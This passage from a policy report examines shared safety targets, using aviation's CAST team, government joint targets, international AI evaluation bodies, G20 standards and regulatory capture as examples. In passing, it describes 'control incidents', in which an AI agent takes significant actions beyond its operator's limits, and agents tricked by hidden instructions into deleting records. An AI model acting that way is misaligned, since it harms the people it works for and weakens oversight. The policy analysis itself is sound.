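CAST estimated that its work had reduced the risk by 73% by the end of the government's 2007 fiscal year, slightly short of the goal. That figure came from the scoring method, so it estimates how much of the old risk the projects should have removed. CAST put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year. Robert Matthews, who wrote AeroSafety World's account, was an FAA analyst who had taken part in the work for over a decade.

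A later and better-known figure for the fall is 83%. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, attributes all of it to the team's projects. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*, an entry that cites the FAA, gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 but credits the team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The second account is more believable. In 2000, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to fit improved systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain, which CAST also supported. Nobody can say how many crashes the order prevented and how many CAST prevented, and there was no similar country without such a team for comparison.

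CAST also changed its measure. Presentations published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, give its original goal as a lower fatal accident rate and its next goal as a cut of at least 50% in fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. Fatality risk, which takes account of how many people an accident kills, may be a better measure, but a fall in it doesn't directly show whether CAST met its original goal.

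Pooled data doesn't guarantee action either. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of planes and helicopters coming close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years, 85 of them very close. The FAA could have seen the pattern before the crash, but nobody had a duty to respond to it by a fixed date.

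There is therefore good evidence that competitors, unions and a regulator can agree on priorities, divide the work and sustain it for years, but weaker evidence on how many lives this saved. Airlines were also unusually willing partners, because they rarely compete by claiming to be safer than their rivals and a crash frightens passengers on every airline. AI developers compete to release more capable models, so they have more to lose from a shared rule that slows them down.

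### Targets shared between government departments

Auditors have found that shared targets often fail on practical details. In 2004 three British departments, responsible for health, education, and culture and sport, took on a joint Public Service Agreement to stop the yearly rise in obesity among children under 11 by 2010. The rate among children aged two to ten had risen from 9.9% in 1995 to 13.4% in 2004. The National Audit Office and two other public watchdogs examined the target in February 2006 and found that local bodies were unsure who was responsible for what and lacked data on the children in their areas. The following year, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the departments for moving slowly.

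The target did have a credible shared measure, a national health survey that none of the three departments could easily manipulate. But the survey couldn't show whether school meals, sport or medical advice was making a difference, so each department could blame the others if the figure got worse. Later surveys suggest that the figure stopped rising at about the time the departments were getting organised. A joint target can therefore be met even if the people who share it have done little.

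The American government has a similar scheme of cross-agency priority goals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the first 14 in 2014. For six of them, the government could not report progress towards a planned level because the goal had no numerical target or the data didn't exist. Only three of the other eight had interim targets. The White House later gave each goal two leaders, one in the president's executive office and one in an agency that did the work.

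These audits contain little about AI, but they are useful for deciding what to do first. The parties should agree on the measure, the data source and each party's task before they announce the target, because agreement is much harder once someone is missing it.

### Joint tests by the network of evaluation bodies

The AI bodies have made the most progress on comparable tests. Their international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It has run three joint exercises. In November 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested shared methods on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. In early 2025 members tested the safeguards of two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, so a country that relied on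 English results could have overestimated how well a model would refuse harmful requests in its own language. Automated graders were sometimes unreliable and disagreed with the people who checked them. The third joint exercise was the 2025 exercise on AI agents.

In February 2026 the members published what they agreed on. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it and give enough detail for others to repeat it. They should also read transcripts to catch errors, state their uncertainty, report each evaluation separately and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. The members hadn't settled how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how rigid report templates should be, what to test first when money is short, or how to test a whole AI system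 rather than the model inside it.

They have since begun to answer these questions. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make results comparable and how to draw out a model's abilities. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises members' separate answers. The French institute would begin by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should share enough for others to understand and trust a result, but withhold details such as biological or hacking datasets.

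This is valuable groundwork, but it isn't yet a joint objective. The members have agreed how to test well, but haven't promised to test any particular model or to act on what they find. Their ambitions on shared data also seem to have shrunk. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* records that in 2024 the founding governments intended to share information about models and monitor specific "AI harms and safety incidents". In December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a new name for the network and a focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

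British and American joint tests have gone further because both institutes examined the same unreleased models. But their joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 shows how hard it is to compare results. The American institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best earlier model's 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private, and the model solved 36% of those at apprentice level, compared with 29% for the best earlier model. An official who read only the American result would have seen no sign of the clear advance in hacking that the British result suggested. Both results could be right, because the institutes used different challenges and comparison models.

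The partnership also imposed no consequences for failure. According to the AI Security Institute, the two institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, research insights and staff. Yet in September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the British side.

### Standards for the 2027 G20 talks

The next attempt at a shared measure will be the standards that the AI Security Institute (AISI) is preparing for the G20. In October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AISI would work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it was not trying to impose requirements. In a letter to the Prime Minister the following month, AISI promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, according to Inc. Russia (2026). These would cover the monitoring of frontier models,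 openness about automated AI research, and risk management.

Burnham hopes leaders will agree his Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). He has accepted that the world can't wait that long to act, The Straits Times reports. Britain and Canada have already agreed to develop "interoperable standards", meaning each could recognise practices that meet the other's standards, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

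The hardest part may be defining what to count. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out their definitions. A control incident happens when an agent breaks its operator's limits by taking significant action that nobody told it to take. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to voluntarily share reports of both with the American testing centre and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These reports could become something like CAST's pool of accident data.

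But the definition leaves out cases in which an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because it treats the agent as having been told to act. That makes sense for studying loss of control, but a hospital would probably still want its case counted if a tricked agent deleted its records. If the G20 standard included such cases and the American one didn't, a company could report different totals for the same events, and a shared goal of fewer incidents would mean different things to the British and American governments.

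Governments still have to decide what happens when a developer fails to meet a standard. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging division of labour in which standards bodies write the technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. It adds that nobody has settled who will have the power to enforce them. Some American states already have such powers. California, for example, has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Legislators elsewhere could use the G20 definitions in similar laws. In the year before Manchester, the network could also have three institutes separately apply the draft standards to the same developer and publish where their conclusions differ.

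### A shared target for fixing serious faults

Suppose Britain had the kind of regulator the business committee wants, and the regulator, AISI and a developer shared the aim of fixing 90% of the serious faults found before a model's release. An outside reviewer would decide which faults were serious. Each party would also have its own duty.

| Party | Duty | Own measure | Consequence of failure |
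|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Report a serious fault within two working days of confirming it, and attack it again within 30 days of a claimed fix, or before release if that is sooner | Share of reports and retests done on time | An outside assessor does the retest at the tester's expense |
| Developer | Fix each serious fault before release, or ask for an exception and give reasons | Share of claimed fixes that survive a retest | The regulator can delay or restrict the release, and fine the company for a false claim |
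| Regulator | Decide on each unfixed fault within five working days and publish the reasons where safe | Share of decisions made on time | Its head must explain the delay to Parliament |

Suppose AISI finds 20 serious faults. The developer claims to have fixed 18 and asks for exceptions for the other two. AISI attacks the model again and breaks two of the fixes, so 16 hold. The developer's own score is 16 out of 18, or 89%, and the joint score is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The four remaining faults go to the regulator, which might require the developer to release the model without the feature that contains two of them, accept a third with extra monitoring, and delay the release until the developer fixes the fourth.

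The parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a fix. A bug in ordinary software can be removed completely. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to repair the two vulnerabilities that the American testers found in ChatGPT Agent. But nobody can prove that a model's safeguards will resist every possible prompt. The parties might instead accept a fix if skilled testers fail to break it in 40 hours of work, and require more hours for more dangerous faults.

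A more serious weakness of the joint score is that all three parties benefit if AISI finds fewer faults. The developer has less to repair, the regulator has fewer awkward decisions to make, and AISI has fewer retests to finish on time. Even without conspiring with the others, AISI could stop testing a little early, and neither of them would complain.

Counting faults that come to light later would help. Suppose a model has 25 serious faults that become known either before release or in the six months after it. A careful tester finds 20 before release, and 16 of the fixes hold. A careless tester finds five, and the developer fixes them all.

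| | Careful tester | Careless tester |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found before release | 20 | 5 |
| Fixes that survive a retest | 16 | 5 |
| Share of the faults found before release | 80% | 100% |
| Share of all 25 known faults | 64% | 20% |

The usual measure ranks the careless tester above the careful one, and the wider measure reverses that order. However, the wider measure arrives too late to affect the release, and a penalty based on it would be unfair because it depends on how hard outsiders look for faults. It is better suited to a yearly review in which testers, developers and regulators would have to explain each fault they missed or left unfixed.

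Britain could try part of this now. AISI and a willing developer could take on the first two duties through their access agreement. A minister could publish a decision on each unfixed fault but couldn't enforce it. In the EU, the AI Office would both test and regulate, so someone else would have to audit its figures.

### When partners become too close

The main objection to joint objectives is that they encourage regulatory capture. People who meet every month, share confidential data and are judged on the same target start to see criticism of one partner as a threat to all of them. A regulator may also hesitate to punish a company if that company's failure would worsen the regulator's own results.

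CAST shows a mild form of this. Asking whether a remedy could avoid a lengthy regulatory process was practical, but it counted against remedies that airlines would adopt only if forced to. The FAA could still impose rules on its own, as it did with terrain warnings. A membership chart published by ICAO lists the National Transportation Safety Board only as an observer, which gave the accident investigators access to the discussions but no part in the decisions.

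A worse case arose at the FAA while it was still working towards the 80% goal. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had flown 46 aircraft without compulsory checks for fuselage cracks. Airlines that reported their own violations could normally avoid a penalty if they had stopped the violation. An FAA supervisor accepted the report but let the aircraft keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights before Southwest completed the checks. Some of the aircraft had cracks. The Southwest employee who dealt with the FAA had been an inspector in the supervisor's office. Two inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the office had become too collaborative with the airline.

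CAST didn't cause this, and voluntary reporting probably still prevents accidents. The mistake was letting the same official manage the friendly relationship and decide whether to enforce the rule. So in the fault-fixing example, the staff who negotiate the shared target should not decide on exceptions or fines. The regulator should also publish the partnership's terms, including who attends its meetings and what each side may keep confidential.

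### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

Developers' gifts raise the same worry. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccine and treatment development. According to *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the government's announcement as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, ministers will provide £100 million. OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for the use of its models, and Anthropic will contribute up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. If these contributions are counted at their stated value, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, would supply up to two-thirds of the lab's initial resources.

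Credits aren't equivalent to cash. A developer presumably values them at its list price, which is more than it pays to run the models. The lab can spend them only on that developer's products, and the tools it builds may later be expensive to move to another company's model. If so, the lab's scientists would have a reason to worry about losing access.

The immediate danger of capture is limited, because the lab isn't meant to test or regulate its donors. But its remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible, and sooner or later somebody will want its opinion on whether a donor's model makes an epidemic more likely. The lab would be a natural body to ask, but the donor's funding would compromise it.

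The government could reduce the problem fairly easily. It could publish the credit agreements, including their length and the grounds on which a company can end them. Companies could commit the credits for a fixed period, so that they couldn't withdraw them after an unwelcome finding. The lab could leave official judgements about its donors' models to AISI. None of this would remove the wider pressure on ministers, who will want to stay on good terms with companies that have just promised them £200 million.

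### Staff who move between testers and developers

People move between government and AI developers in both directions. AISI could hardly have learned to test frontier models so quickly without its recruits from the leading developers. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, formerly the Prime Minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the new biosecurity lab on the company's behalf. Nothing suggests that he or AISI's recruits acted improperly. The risk is that testers will avoid annoying a developer they hope to work for.

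Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether officials who later join private firms are more lenient while in government. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who left for private firms had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively before leaving, although some groups were more lenient. One explanation is that winning difficult cases in public shows employers a lawyer's skill, whereas few people notice when an examiner rejects a weak patent.

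AI testers could resemble either group. Breaking a famous model's safeguards makes a researcher more employable if people hear about it. When the finding stays in a private report, only the developer knows, and the developer may prefer to hire someone easier to work with. Publishing findings under the names of the staff who made them, where security allows, would give ambitious testers a reason to be tough.

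A ban on hiring from developers would do more harm than good while so few people have the skills. A narrower rule could keep recruits from testing their former employer's models for a year or two and require them to give up any shares in the company. Staff who are discussing a job with a developer should have to say so and stop working on its models at once. After the Southwest case, Congress barred former FAA inspectors for two years from dealing with the agency on behalf of an airline they had overseen. Britain's rules on the jobs civil servants take after leaving government also allow waiting periods and limits on lobbying, but enforcement has often been weak. If a government wants AISI's staff to accept a long wait, it will probably have to pay them during it, since they could earn much more by leaving before the rule takes effect.
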